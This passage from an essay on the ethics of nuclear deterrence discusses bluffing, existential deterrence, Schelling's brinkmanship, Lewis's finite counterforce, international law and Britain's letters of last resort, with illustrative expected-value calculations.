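Dworkin's judgement of the leader does not depend on his claim about the officers. Even if they have a forbidden intention, the leader does not share it, and he may do much less wrong than a leader who has it. He could still be at fault for giving them the intention.

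### Leading others to intend murder

The Catholic Herald article made the natural-law objection that a bluffing leader intends his subordinates to be willing to commit murder. A defender could reply that the leader merely foresees their willingness, because his plan would work just as well if every officer secretly planned to refuse but acted convincingly. But if a leader chooses and trains his crews to be truly willing because that is the only reliable way to make them look willing, he is using their willingness as a means and therefore intends it, on the usual doctrine of double effect.

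Grisez added that a leader's private decision does not change the public policy. He imagined that President Reagan and a few advisers had secretly decided never to order retaliation, and said this would be to their personal credit. But the American government had officially stated that deterrence depended on the "assured capability and manifest will" to inflict disproportionate damage on the Soviet Union, and Congress relied on such statements when it funded the forces. Grisez concluded that the public policy would still include a murderous intention, as would the acts of the people who sustained it. Citizens would share in that intention unless they really rejected the policy.

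It would be strange to say that McMahan's imaginary country intends to retaliate when the only person who could give the order has decided never to give it. Grisez's argument applies better to real countries. A president who decides never to fire binds only himself. If he dies or loses the next election, someone else takes command of weapons ready for use and crews willing to fire them.

### How anyone could tell

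Even if bluffing is morally permissible, that excuses a government only if it is actually bluffing. McMahan saw no reason to believe that Reagan was. He pointed out that President Truman, whom he considered in some ways morally more sensitive than Reagan, had ordered the destruction of two Japanese cities after much less provocation than a nuclear attack. Truman's decision shows that moral scruples do not reliably stop a president from killing civilians. But Truman was trying to end a war, whereas retaliation might achieve nothing, so his decision does not show that a president would kill civilians for no purpose.

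Direct evidence of a bluff might be a leader's private diary recording the decision, a secret instruction to his deputies, or a hidden device that prevented the weapons from firing. Enemy spies would be looking for such evidence too, and any proof that became public while the policy was in force would also reach the enemy, so the bluff would fail. British prime ministers keep secret the letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if the government is destroyed.

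Official statements do little to show whether a government is bluffing, since a bluffing government would say the same things as a sincere one. Reagan told Americans in October 1986 that their "only real defence" was still a policy of mutual destruction and the slaughter of civilians. Finnis, who quotes the remark, also warns that reassuring statements can be false. He and his co-authors found that the British government deliberately misled religious and humanitarian leaders about its bombing in the Second World War without changing its operations. A government that bluffs about retaliation deceives in the opposite direction, by pretending to be less scrupulous than it is.

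Leaders may not know themselves whether they would fire. Kenny thought that even a president could not know what orders he would give in a real crisis. A leader who has left the decision open is not bluffing, and one who has decided not to fire might still change his mind in the shock of an attack. McMahan's leader avoids this problem only because McMahan supposes that the leader can reliably predict what he would do.

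The most direct evidence comes from people who have left office. History News Network's *The Human Button* describes a BBC radio programme for which the historian Peter Hennessy interviewed politicians, military commanders and bomber crews who had operated the British deterrent. According to The American Prospect's *Human Button* (2008), Denis Healey, Defence Secretary in the 1960s, indicated that he would not have ordered retaliation even if a Soviet attack had destroyed Britain. The programme also included an old interview in which James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, indicated that he would have retaliated.

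Healey's statement is the closest of these to an admission of bluffing, but it doesn't show that Britain was bluffing. He was not the prime minister, and Callaghan gave the opposite answer. Both men were describing what they would have done in a crisis that never came. A retired politician may want to be remembered as humane, or to protect a deterrent on which his successors still rely. But Healey also said that he had to hide his view during exercises to keep his job. If so, even colleagues who watched him rehearse a nuclear war could not have told that he was unwilling to fight one. His fear of dismissal also supports McMahan's claim that nuclear deterrence requires officials to be willing to retaliate, or at least to seem so.

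## Deterring by uncertainty about what would happen

A leader who has not decided whether he would retaliate does not intend to kill civilians, and he isn't bluffing. If the enemy's doubt about what he would do is enough to prevent an attack, deterrence may not require him to intend to kill civilians or to lie. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought nuclear deterrence already worked mainly through such doubts. Schelling had earlier described a more dangerous method, in which a state deliberately creates a risk of war that it cannot fully control.

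### Bundy and existential deterrence

Bundy made his case in "The Bishops and the Bomb", which The New York Review of Books published in June 1983, and in the 1984 essay "Existential Deterrence and Its Consequences". The earlier article reviewed the American bishops' pastoral letter and a presidential commission's report on nuclear forces.

Barnett (2001), in *What Deters?*, summarised and then criticised Bundy's argument that a state will deter an attack if it can still deliver a nuclear reply afterwards, because the reply would do unacceptable damage to the attacker's country. The attacker can't be confident of destroying every weapon first, because it doesn't know how accurate or reliable its own missiles would be, how many of the victim's would survive, or whether the victim would launch them on warning. It has to expect at least one to get through. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*,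 Lewis agreed with Bundy that the main safeguard against nuclear adventures is each side's awareness that it has almost no idea what would happen during or after a nuclear war.

On this view, official doctrine matters little. An American president might promise to spare Soviet cities or threaten to destroy them, but the Soviet leaders would face the same submarines either way. *Conflicting Conceptions of Deterrence* (1985) credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with arguing persuasively, along similar lines, that mutual assured destruction is a fact whether or not any state adopts it as a policy. Lewis added that war plans nobody intends to follow can still frighten an enemy, since the enemy can't tell them from the plans that are intended.

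The argument also makes it easier to say what kind of arsenal a state needs. Barnett quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman, who called Bundy's idea "immensely seductive" because it sets only negative standards. The weapons must not be vulnerable, provocative, prone to accidents or an obstacle to arms control. If they meet these standards, it doesn't matter how many there are or where they are aimed. Lewis pointed out that Americans trusted their arsenal of the late 1940s to deter Stalin, though it was tiny compared with that of the 1980s.

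But an attacker has to consider both whether the victim's weapons would still work and whether anyone would fire them. A submarine that is certain to survive does not deter an enemy who is certain that its captain will never be ordered to fire. Bundy's argument therefore requires some doubt about the victim's decision as well as about the weapons. It does not require much doubt, since even a small chance of losing its largest cities may outweigh anything the attacker could gain.

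### Mere possession

Under Dworkin's policy of mere possession, a state keeps its arsenal but openly has no plan either to use it or not to use it. This differs from keeping its plans secret, because the enemy is supposed to know that there is no plan to discover.

Dworkin thought that, leaving aside the policy's effect on the enemy, the risk of retaliation would be lower than if the state intended to retaliate and higher than if it were bluffing. The invented figures used earlier can illustrate this. An attack and the retaliation would each kill 100 million people, and the chance of an attack is 1 per cent. If an undecided government would retaliate half the time, the expected deaths are:

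- with a sincere intention to retaliate: 0.01 × 200 million = 2 million
- with mere possession: 0.01 × 150 million = 1.5 million
- with a bluff that the enemy believes: 0.01 × 100 million = 1 million

Dworkin concluded that someone who cares only about consequences should prefer mere possession to ordinary deterrence. But he left aside how indecision would affect the enemy, which could easily reverse the result. If the enemy found indecision less frightening and the chance of an attack rose from 1 per cent to more than about 1.33 per cent, mere possession would lead to more deaths than the sincere intention. McMahan's imaginary country Incertia, whose leaders avoid deciding what they would do, is in this position.

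Even if mere possession were safer, an undecided government would not be innocent just because it had no intention. A man who drives to a party where he expects to drink, without having decided how to get home, does not intend to drive drunk. If he then kills someone on the way back, it's no excuse that he never planned to drive drunk. He should have thought about it when he could still have left the car at home. A government that has thought about the question and refuses to answer it is more blameworthy than this driver, since it knows it might one day have to decide within minutes.

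Dworkin called mere possession "problematic" to the extent that the government leaves retaliation open. He said little more about it, but his test for the two missile-deflection devices suggests a further objection. The test was whether the plan would still work if the enemy's civilians became safer. Suppose the enemy built shelters that protected everyone in its cities. A government that kept its arsenal only because it had not got round to dismantling it would have no reason to mind. A government that relied on the arsenal for deterrence might have to look for weapons that could penetrate the shelters. It would then be using the danger to civilians as a means, although it had never decided to kill them.

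It is also doubtful whether a state can keep a usable arsenal without deciding anything. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* argues that "studied ambiguity", meaning threats that leave the threatener's options open, is credible only if the state prepares to carry out the threat. These preparations give the state the means and the disposition to act, and it might then act because it misread the other side's intentions. The article does not rule out ambiguity completely, but says that a state forced to rely on it should stop doing so as soon as possible, for example through balanced disarmament.

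### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling was suspicious of the advice to keep the enemy guessing. Someone who says only that he *may* retaliate admits that he can still choose not to, and the enemy can guess that he will hold back to avoid being destroyed. If the enemy then attacks and he does not retaliate, his next threat will be even less believable. Schelling thought uncertainty could deter reliably only if the outcome did not depend entirely on what the threatener wanted.

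One of his examples is a quarrel in a rowing boat. If one person threatens to overturn the boat and drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him. But if he starts rocking it, the other has a reason to row, because the boat might tip over even though neither of them wants it to. Similarly, a driver whose passenger pulls a gun can floor the accelerator until the passenger throws the gun out of the window. The driver only has to accept some danger of a crash, and doesn't have to be willing to kill himself.

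A numerical example shows why such a threat may succeed where a plain threat of war fails. Suppose an aggressor wants to seize a territory worth 10 to its defender and 5 to the aggressor, and each side would lose 1,000 in a war.

1. If the defender does nothing, it loses 10. If it starts a war, it loses 1,000. It will therefore not choose war, and the aggressor knows this.
2. Now suppose that the defender can create a risk of war, r, instead. The expected cost to the defender is 1,000r. This is less than 10 as long as r is below 1 per cent, so the defender would rather run such a risk than lose the territory.
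3. The aggressor faces the same expected cost of 1,000r but stands to gain only 5. It will hold back if r is above about 0.5 per cent.
4. Any risk between 0.5 and 1 per cent is therefore small enough for the defender to accept and large enough to stop the aggressor.

Schelling's chapter "Randomization of Promises and Threats" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) gives a formula for the smallest risk of war that deters. If the aggressor's gain is 1 and its loss in a war is X, the risk must be greater than 1/(1 + X). In the example, X is 1,000/5, or 200, so the exact threshold is 1/201. This is slightly below 0.5 per cent because an aggressor who ends up in a war also doesn't get the territory.

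The method favours whichever side cares more about the territory. If it were worth 20 to the aggressor, deterrence would require a risk of about 2 per cent, but the defender would not accept more than 1 per cent. The defender also needs a reasonable prospect of success. Once the aggressor has taken the territory, a risk of 0.7 per cent carries an expected loss of 7 for the defender, so it is worth running only if the defender has more than a 70 per cent chance of regaining the territory.

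Schelling saw another advantage in threatening a risk of war rather than certain war. Threats can fail for reasons nobody foresees, and the defender then loses less if it has threatened only a risk. The enemy may misunderstand the threat, or its generals may already be out of control. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 2 per cent. If the defender had bound itself to go to war, its expected loss would be 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is more than the territory is worth. If it had threatened only a 0.6 per cent risk of war, its expected loss would be about 0.02 × (10 + 6), or 0.3. So threatening a small risk of war can be worthwhile even where threatening certain war would not be, however credible that threat was.

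To raise the risk, a government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as sending troops into a disputed area or introducing a new kind of weapon. It can't just announce a new percentage. Schelling accordingly compared the American forces in Western Europe to a series of trip wires, each attached to a device that might or might not go off. People had often compared them to a single trip wire that would certainly set off a nuclear war if Soviet troops crossed it.

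The element of chance comes partly from accidents and false alarms, but Schelling thought that even calm and responsible governments are unpredictable in a crisis. What a government decides may depend on who is in the room, whether its experts have finished a particular study, and how much it has left to officers on the spot. He defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper, where one may slip and drag the enemy down too, rather than to a cliff edge where one can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

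His criticism of keeping the enemy guessing mainly concerned limited aggression, such as the invasion of a neutral country, after which an unharmed government could calmly decide that the country was not worth a nuclear war. It does not refute Bundy, whose argument is most plausible for a large attack on a nuclear power's own territory. The survivors would be frightened, angry and badly informed, and an enemy could hardly count on them to decide calmly, so the uncertainty would exist without anyone having to create it.

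### Cuba, 1962

Schelling's own example of a successful risk was the American landing in Lebanon in 1958. The most famous case came in October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered the navy to stop further shipments of weapons rather than bomb the missiles, and American nuclear forces went on high alert. These steps removed no missiles, but they brought the two sides' forces close together when both were ready to fight.

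Several things then happened that neither leader had chosen. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. The same day, another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and fighters from both countries took off. American ships were also dropping small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The next day, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

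The danger put pressure on both sides, as one would expect from Schelling's account. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis is therefore poor evidence that whoever creates a risk wins, and better evidence that two governments can come close to war even when both want to avoid it.

The Cuban missile crisis also shows how unrealistic it is to expect a government to keep the risk within a narrow range. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president had put the chance of the Soviet Union going to war at between one in three and even. In the numerical example, the territory is worth 10 to the defender, but it would have to be worth at least 333 for the defender to accept a risk of one in three. Kennedy may have greatly overestimated the danger, but if so, he misjudged the quantity a brinkman most needs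 to know. The peaceful outcome does not show that the risk was small. Schelling remarked of crises in general that a man who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to conclude that the game is safe.

### Whether it is wrong to create the risk

The wrongful intentions principle does not seem to condemn brinkmanship. Kennedy did not intend a nuclear war, even conditionally, and he would have been horrified if one had begun. Likewise, the man who rocks the boat does not intend to drown anyone.

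But he does intend to endanger the other person, since his plan depends on it. Suppose that a man wants his neighbour to stop parking in his drive. He loads a gun with a round chosen at random from a box of 199 blanks and one live bullet, points it at the neighbour's daughter, and pulls the trigger. He hopes that she will be unhurt, and she almost certainly will be. Most people would still think that he had done something terrible, and that planning it would have been wrong even if he had lost his nerve. Deliberately exposing an innocent person to a risk of death to pressure someone else is itself wrong, so the wrongful intentions principle applies to the intention to do it.

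This objection is harder to apply to existential deterrence. A government that tries to make its arsenal as safe as it can and never manipulates the danger is less like the man with the gun. But it still benefits from the enemy's fear for its own cities, and if it keeps the weapons for that reason, it intends the danger to continue.

McMahan's principle that it is wrong to risk doing wrong also counts against both policies, because an undecided or frightened government might end up destroying cities. But the principle covers only part of the danger in brinkmanship. If the captain of the Soviet submarine had fired his torpedo in a panic, Kennedy would not have been the one who used nuclear weapons. Blaming Kennedy for that risk too requires a broader principle against endangering innocent people, whoever would kill them.

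Such a principle can't forbid every risk, since governments endanger innocent people whenever they build a road. Brinkmanship risks the lives of people in the enemy's cities and in countries that have no part in the dispute. A defender might say that the enemy can end the danger at any time by giving way, but these people have no power to end it.

The numerical example also leaves these people out. The defender accepts a risk of up to 1 per cent because it counts only its own loss of 1,000. If it gave equal weight to the enemy's loss, the total loss from a war would be 2,000, and the largest risk worth running to save a territory worth 10 would be 0.5 per cent. That is almost exactly the smallest risk that deters the aggressor, so almost no level of risk would both deter the aggressor and be worth running. If the defender also considered the damage to the rest of the world, no level would.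 Brinkmanship over a limited stake is therefore hard to justify even to a consequentialist, unless the stake includes something more, such as preventing later and more dangerous aggression.

### A determined opponent

Schelling's formula shows why uncertainty might fail to deter an enemy that wants something badly enough. If the aggressor valued the territory at 500 instead of 5, only a risk above one in three would stop it, and a defender who valued it at 10 would never run such a risk.

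Barnett, a former member of the American delegation to the strategic arms talks, raised this objection to existential deterrence. He was responding to Admiral Stansfield Turner, who wanted the nuclear powers to store their warheads far from the launchers and eventually keep no more than 200 each. Barnett thought Turner assumed that other leaders would fear a few explosions as much as Americans would. But Germany and Japan fought on through devastating bombing in the Second World War, and in 1918 the new Soviet government signed a treaty that cost it 34 per cent of its population and 54 per cent of its industry. Barnett also thought weapons deter better when they are ready for use, just as a burglar fears a gun pointed at him more than one in a drawer upstairs.

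Barnett's historical examples are weaker than they look. Germany and Japan were already at war and faced defeat if they stopped, which is different from starting a war in the expectation of losing one's cities. The Soviet government gave up territory, and most of the people living there survived. Barnett was more convincing when he objected that existential deterrence does not protect allies. An enemy may well doubt that an American president would risk New York for a foreign city, and the existence of American weapons does not remove that doubt.

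There is little agreement on how often nuclear threats of any kind have worked. In *The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Ward Wilson claimed that the record contains more obvious failures than obvious successes. He also argued that destroying cities rarely affects the outcome of a war, so it is puzzling that threatening to destroy them should be effective. Culp disputed his case in *A Critical Examination of "The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence"*, and the two continued the argument in the same journal. Whether a threat worked is difficult to settle because, when no attack follows, there may have been other reasons for that. It is even harder to find out whether *ambiguity* deters, since this requires comparing cases where the weapons and stakes were similar but the threats were more or less definite.

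Barnett regarded Iraq's failure to use chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War as the one piece of evidence that nuclear weapons can deter such attacks. Before the fighting, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that Iraq would pay an unspecified "terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq did not use chemical weapons, but it set fire to hundreds of oil wells, which the same warning covered. Bush's Secretary of State, James Baker, later wrote that he had deliberately left the Iraqis with the impression that a chemical attack might bring nuclear retaliation, although Bush had already decided against it. If fear of nuclear weapons did restrain Saddam, only he was uncertain about whether the United States would use them, and the American policy was closer to a bluff than to mere possession of the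 weapons.

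## Whether to retaliate after deterrence has failed

Once deterrence has failed and an enemy has attacked, a leader who still has nuclear weapons has to decide whether to use them. Kavka's paradox assumes that using them would then be wrong, which is easy to accept if retaliation means burning cities for revenge. But Lewis doubted that a real commander could ever know that retaliation would achieve nothing but revenge, and concluded that actual nuclear deterrence is not paradoxical.

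### What retaliation would cost

In the example used earlier to explain Kavka's argument, retaliation doubles the number of deaths and saves nobody, and nearly all of the people it kills had no part in the decision to attack. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny saw little moral difference between the country that attacks first and the one that attacks second. He also thought retaliation would not serve the attacked country's interests. Kavka observed that strategists usually say this only about limited attacks, after which the attacked country still has cities to lose. They seem not to consider retaliation after total destruction irrational, apparently because they count only the retaliator's losses.

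Smoke from burning cities could also cool the climate and ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war, an effect known as nuclear winter. In a 2022 *Nature Food* paper, Lili Xia and colleagues used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would have no food two years after wars of different sizes. They estimated about 2.5 billion for a war between India and Pakistan that put 47 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and more than 5 billion for a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes. These figures assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops.

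On these estimates, the first 47 million tonnes of soot account for 2.5 billion people and the next 103 million tonnes for about 2.8 billion more. A state that retaliated massively after its own cities had burned could therefore still starve huge numbers of people. But scientists disagree about the amount of soot. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a regional war with 100 small weapons and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. The effect on the climate also depends on what burns, so a strike on missile silos in open country would probably do far less harm than a strike on cities.

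### Punishment, promises and example

The leaders who ordered an attack would deserve punishment, but nuclear weapons are a very poor way to punish them, because the leaders might be safe in a bunker while millions of their subjects died. Similarly, a court would have to spare a murderer if it could execute him only by killing everyone on his street.

Arguably, citizens who support their government share its guilt. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis thought that revenge on a population that freely backed its government would at least be better aimed than revenge on people who obeyed out of fear, though it would still kill infants. He noticed that this would put a Soviet officer ready to destroy American cities in a better moral position than an American officer ready to destroy Soviet ones. He hoped to avoid this uncomfortable conclusion by showing that the American officers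 did not really intend useless revenge.

A threat also does not bind a leader to keep his word as a promise might, because the person threatened would want him to break it. The government may have promised its allies or its own citizens that it would retaliate, but someone who has promised to do something terrible should usually break the promise. Gauthier once argued that leaders had a different reason to carry out a failed threat, which was that making it had been rational. He later withdrew this argument for threats that would bring disaster on the person who made them.

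Retaliation might deter other states. If a state destroyed its rival and went unpunished, other governments might conclude that they could gain from a nuclear attack. Courts punish criminals partly for this reason, and Kavka thought that familiarity with such cases makes nuclear retaliation look more reasonable than it is. In a special deterrent situation, any such benefit is by definition absent or outweighed.

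The definition does not show that the benefit of retaliating would be small in the real world, but the benefit would have to be very large to outweigh the deaths. Suppose that retaliation would kill 100 million people and that a later nuclear war would kill 200 million. Retaliation would save lives overall only if it reduced the chance of the later war by more than 50 percentage points. Every government would already have learned a frightening lesson about nuclear war from the survivors of the first attack, so it is hard to believe that a second massacre would add much. Retaliating to prevent a later war would also mean killing people to influence third parties, which the rule of discrimination forbids.

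The best reason for using the weapons is that the enemy may not have finished attacking. If it has missiles left, destroying some of them might save survivors.

### What a commander could know

According to Lewis, the commander-in-chief would know after a large attack that there had been many explosions, and roughly where some of them were. He probably would not know how powerful they were, whether they had gone off on the ground or in the air, or which way the wind was carrying the fallout. He also could not tell whether the predictions of plague, anarchy and economic collapse would come true. He would therefore be far from knowing whether he still had a country to protect.

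He also would not know how best to protect it. Surrender might be best, or it might be better to destroy the enemy's unfired missiles, to answer in kind on a small scale in the hope of stopping the war, or to destroy resources that would let the enemy dominate the postwar world. Each course might fail, and a counterattack might provoke strikes that the enemy would not otherwise have made. Lewis claimed only that some counterattack *might* be right.

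By "right" he meant the best gamble on the evidence, not the choice that would turn out best. In his example, someone has locked all the antitoxin for an epidemic in a safe and lost the combination. Dialling the correct number would save the most lives, but that person doesn't know it, so the right choice is to look for a safecracker.

Some invented figures show how hard the commander's decision would be. Suppose the enemy has enough weapons left to kill another 60 million of his people. A strike on those weapons would destroy half of them and kill 5 million people in the enemy's country, and there would then be a 60 per cent chance that the enemy fired the rest. The expected deaths are:

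- if he strikes: 5 million + 0.6 × 30 million = 23 million
- if he does nothing and the enemy has a 50 per cent chance of firing: 0.5 × 60 million = 30 million
- if he does nothing and the enemy has a 20 per cent chance of firing: 0.2 × 60 million = 12 million

Striking is better if the enemy would otherwise be more than about 38 per cent likely to fire. The commander might have only minutes to guess whether the likelihood is that high.

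Kenny drew the opposite lesson from similar facts. He pointed out that seven command organisations, working in six languages, controlled the nuclear weapons in Europe, and that officers might have about ten minutes to respond to a Soviet cruise missile. He thought nobody could carry out a coherent plan in such conditions. He also noted that a just war requires some hope of victory, and he thought a limited attack on an enemy ready to reply massively would be reckless folly. Lewis would agree that the commander could not be confident of success. But doing nothing would also be a gamble, and Kenny does not show that it would always be the better one.

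The men in the submarines and missile fields would know even less. Lewis thought they should normally obey an order to fire, because it would come from someone with much the same aims and probably better information, and because obedience was their only hope of acting together. This reasoning holds only if the order is an attempt to save lives, so it gives a crew no reason to obey if they can see that their targets are cities.

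### Why Lewis thought the paradox disappears

Lewis used this uncertainty to describe an intention he thought was innocent. A state can intend to counterattack if and only if it would be right, and to do no more damage than would be right. If the enemy attacks and the state does as it intended, the state does nothing wrong, so the wrongful intentions principle gives no reason to condemn the intention.

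Such a limited intention helps only if it is strong enough to prevent an attack, and Lewis insisted that it is. So many Soviet missiles stood near other things the government valued that even a very precise strike on them would have destroyed much else. The Soviet leaders would also have feared losing the missiles themselves, which they would need all the more after angering an enemy. And they could not be sure that the Americans would keep to their limited intention.

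Suppose instead that the officers intend to massacre cities whether or not it would be right. Lewis called this intention wicked and said that the officers should lose their posts at once. But he saw no paradox, because it was never right to form an intention that is both dangerous and unnecessary for deterrence.

The second part of Lewis's argument is much stronger than the first. Kavka's paradox requires a commander who has conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. He can have these without knowing that retaliation is useless, just as a person can have conclusive reasons not to drive blindfolded although he might arrive safely. Lewis thought that an all-out attack on cities could not possibly be right, so the paradox would return if only an intention to make such an attack could deter the enemy. Whether actual deterrence is paradoxical depends mainly on his factual claim that a more limited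 intention deters well enough.

### Finite counterforce

Lewis worked out the military side of this proposal in his essay "Finite Counterforce", which appeared in full in 1989. An authorised abridgement, *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT* (1986), takes its title from two nicknames. A "MADman" believes in mutual assured destruction and wants a modest number of weapons that can survive an attack, but if deterrence fails, he can only use them to destroy cities. A "NUT", or nuclear use theorist, plans to attack the enemy's forces. His war plans are less murderous, but he wants so many accurate weapons that each side has a reason to strike first and to keep building more.

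Lewis thought that the MADman and the NUT both overestimate how hard it is to deter an enemy. The MADman makes his threat dreadful to compensate for its being unbelievable, while the NUT tries to make his believable by preparing to win something. But a sensible burglar avoids a house with a tiger in it without considering what the tiger would gain by eating him. If the existence of the weapons is frightening enough to deter an enemy, a state can buy the MADman's small arsenal and intend to use it as the NUT would.

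If deterrence fails, the state should therefore use its surviving weapons against the enemy's remaining weapons, and it should accept a less effective attack to spare civilians. Lewis thought the state should value the lives of the enemy's soldiers and civilians, though less than those of the people it was defending. It could not expect to disarm the enemy completely, but even if tens of millions were already dead, saving tens of millions more would still be worthwhile.

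Building an arsenal suited to destroying cities seems odd if the state intends never to use it on them. Lewis answered that the state could choose more suitable weapons as long as it did not increase its ability to strike first. More accurate warheads could be fewer and have smaller explosive yields. Better communications after an attack would help the state retaliate but not launch a surprise attack, since peacetime communications are already excellent.

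The plan's chances of success also depend on the enemy. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) notes that Russia and China have forces that could survive an attack, while North Korea's arsenal is small and vulnerable. A few surviving American weapons might destroy much of what North Korea had left. Against Russia they might make little difference, so the commander would have to weigh the deaths they caused against a much smaller expected benefit.

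Attacking weapons does not necessarily spare cities either. In War on the Rocks in 2023, the nuclear policy analyst James Acton called it a myth that counterforce strikes would always spare them. Typical targets include command centres as well as missiles, and a command centre may be in the middle of a capital. To spare cities, Lewis's commander would have to leave some of the most useful targets alone.

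### The all-out threat in the background

Kavka and Kenny suspected that every limited threat relies on an unlimited one, an objection Kenny also made to the double-effect defence. If they were right, the innocent intention Lewis described would work only because the state also intended to answer an all-out attack with one of its own.

Lewis replied that a commander could not tell that an attack was all-out, since he would not know how many weapons the enemy had kept back. Even in the worst case, the commander could launch a limited counterattack in the hope of doing some good. Lewis hoped and believed that this was all the United States intended. He thought any further intention would be unnecessary, because fear of such a counterattack would still deter the enemy.

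This answers the charge that the state must intend a massacre, but not the whole objection. Lewis himself holds that the state's weapons and plans enable it to destroy cities, and that the enemy's fear that it might do so helps keep the peace. By Dworkin's test, the state may therefore still be using the danger to civilians as a means, although it does not intend to kill them.

Kavka raised a different objection when he discussed a policy he called Scrupulous Retaliation, under which a state intends to strike only military and economic targets far from cities. He accepted that almost any nuclear threat would probably deter the cautious governments of his day. But a more reckless leader might later come to power, and other governments might recognise the danger too late, as the democracies had with Hitler. If the limited threat made war more likely, it could endanger more civilians on both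 sides than the unlimited one.

In the earlier example, an intention to retaliate fully comes with a 1 per cent chance of an attack, so expected deaths are 2 million. If scrupulous retaliation would kill 10 million people instead of 100 million, and the chance of an attack stayed the same, expected deaths would fall to 0.01 × 110 million, or 1.1 million. But if the milder threat raised the chance of an attack above about 1.8 per cent, expected deaths would exceed 2 million.

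Kavka added that an enemy who knew of the policy could protect his valuable assets by moving them into cities. If the leaders kept the policy secret, their crews would still be ready to carry out a massacre. These doubts explain why he remained undecided about whether real deterrence needs an immoral intention, while Lewis was confident that it does not. They disagreed much less about what to do once a war had begun. Kavka thought that only scrupulous attacks would probably be permissible then, if any were.

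### War plans and the law

Lewis warned against inferring intentions from war plans. He thought drawing up terrible plans might even make officials more cautious, because it taught them what a nuclear war would be like. Declared policy can be misleading too. Payne (2023), an advocate of counterforce targeting, recalls that in 1964 US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara called for a threat to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. McNamara said less openly that the United States had more limited options and would not necessarily follow these guidelines in a war.

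Plans are still evidence of what a nation intends. Kavka suggested that a group intends to do something in certain circumstances if it can do it, has plans to do it, and probably would do it. By this test, a nation could intend a massacre even if its president had not decided on one, provided that its officers and procedures would probably lead to one. Lewis was right that a plan alone proves little, but a defender of his view also has to show that the worst plans would probably not be carried out.

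American guidance has since moved closer to the intention Lewis recommended. In 2013, the Obama administration stated that its war plans applied the principles of distinction and proportionality and sought to minimise harm to civilians. Distinction is the legal counterpart of the just-war rule of discrimination. The administration also said that the United States would not intentionally target civilians, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review repeated this. But the 2013 guidance did not adopt Lewis's small arsenal, because it required significant counterforce capabilities and rejected minimum deterrence.

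In *The Nuclear Necessity Principle*, Jeffrey Lewis and Scott Sagan (2016) argue that American plans would need major changes to meet these standards. They want the president to promise not to use a nuclear weapon against any target that conventional weapons could reliably destroy. That would prevent much needless killing, but the remaining nuclear strikes could still be disproportionate.

The International Court of Justice found in a non-binding advisory opinion of July 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But by seven votes to seven, with its president's casting vote, it declined to decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which "the very survival of a State would be at stake". This exception could perhaps cover a strike that might still save the country, but not pure revenge, which comes too late to save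 anyone.

The court did not settle whether one side in a war may break the law to punish the other for breaking it, a practice called reprisal. It said only that any such right would be limited by proportionality. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, forbids reprisals against civilians. The United States has not ratified it, and Britain and France joined on the understanding that its new rules do not cover nuclear weapons.

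The judges also held that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. This resembles the wrongful intentions principle but applies to threats rather than intentions, so it would prohibit bluffing about an illegal use of force but not secretly intending one.

### Whether the public would object

A leader who ordered a massacre might not face much resistance from voters. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a survey of a representative sample of Americans in July 2015. Respondents read a fictional news story in which Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, and the United States invaded. The president could continue the ground war, in which 20,000 more American soldiers were expected to die, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear weapon on the city of Mashhad.

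When participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56 per cent preferred to use it. When they read that it would kill 2 million, about 48 per cent did. With either death toll, close to 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike. People who favoured the death penalty were more likely to prefer the bomb, which suggests that some of them wanted to punish Iran as well as to save soldiers.

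The imaginary strike was meant to spare soldiers, so these answers do not show how many people would support revenge that could save nobody. Respondents were also reading a story at home rather than living through a war. But if half of them would support killing 2 million civilians to spare 20,000 soldiers, a leader can hardly count on public opinion to restrain him after a nuclear attack on his own country.

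### The letters of last resort

Every British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, telling the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines what to do if he is no longer alive to decide. According to Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), a commander may open his letter only if a nuclear attack has killed both the prime minister and the person appointed to take nuclear decisions in his place. Officials offer the prime minister several drafts and bring a shredder for those he rejects. AP's *The Latest* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham was to write his letters after taking office on 20 July 2026.

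Nobody has published a letter, but the historian Peter Hennessy describes four likely instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put yourself under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia. McKeon (2024), in *‘Grim briefings’ on nuclear option await Starmer on first day as PM*, reports that Robin Butler, the official who briefed John Major and Tony Blair, called the choice an "agonising decision". When a new prime minister replaces the letters, officials destroy the old ones unopened. Replacing them can take time, and Blair was troubled that a submarine that had gone to sea just before he took office would carry Major's letter for nearly three months.

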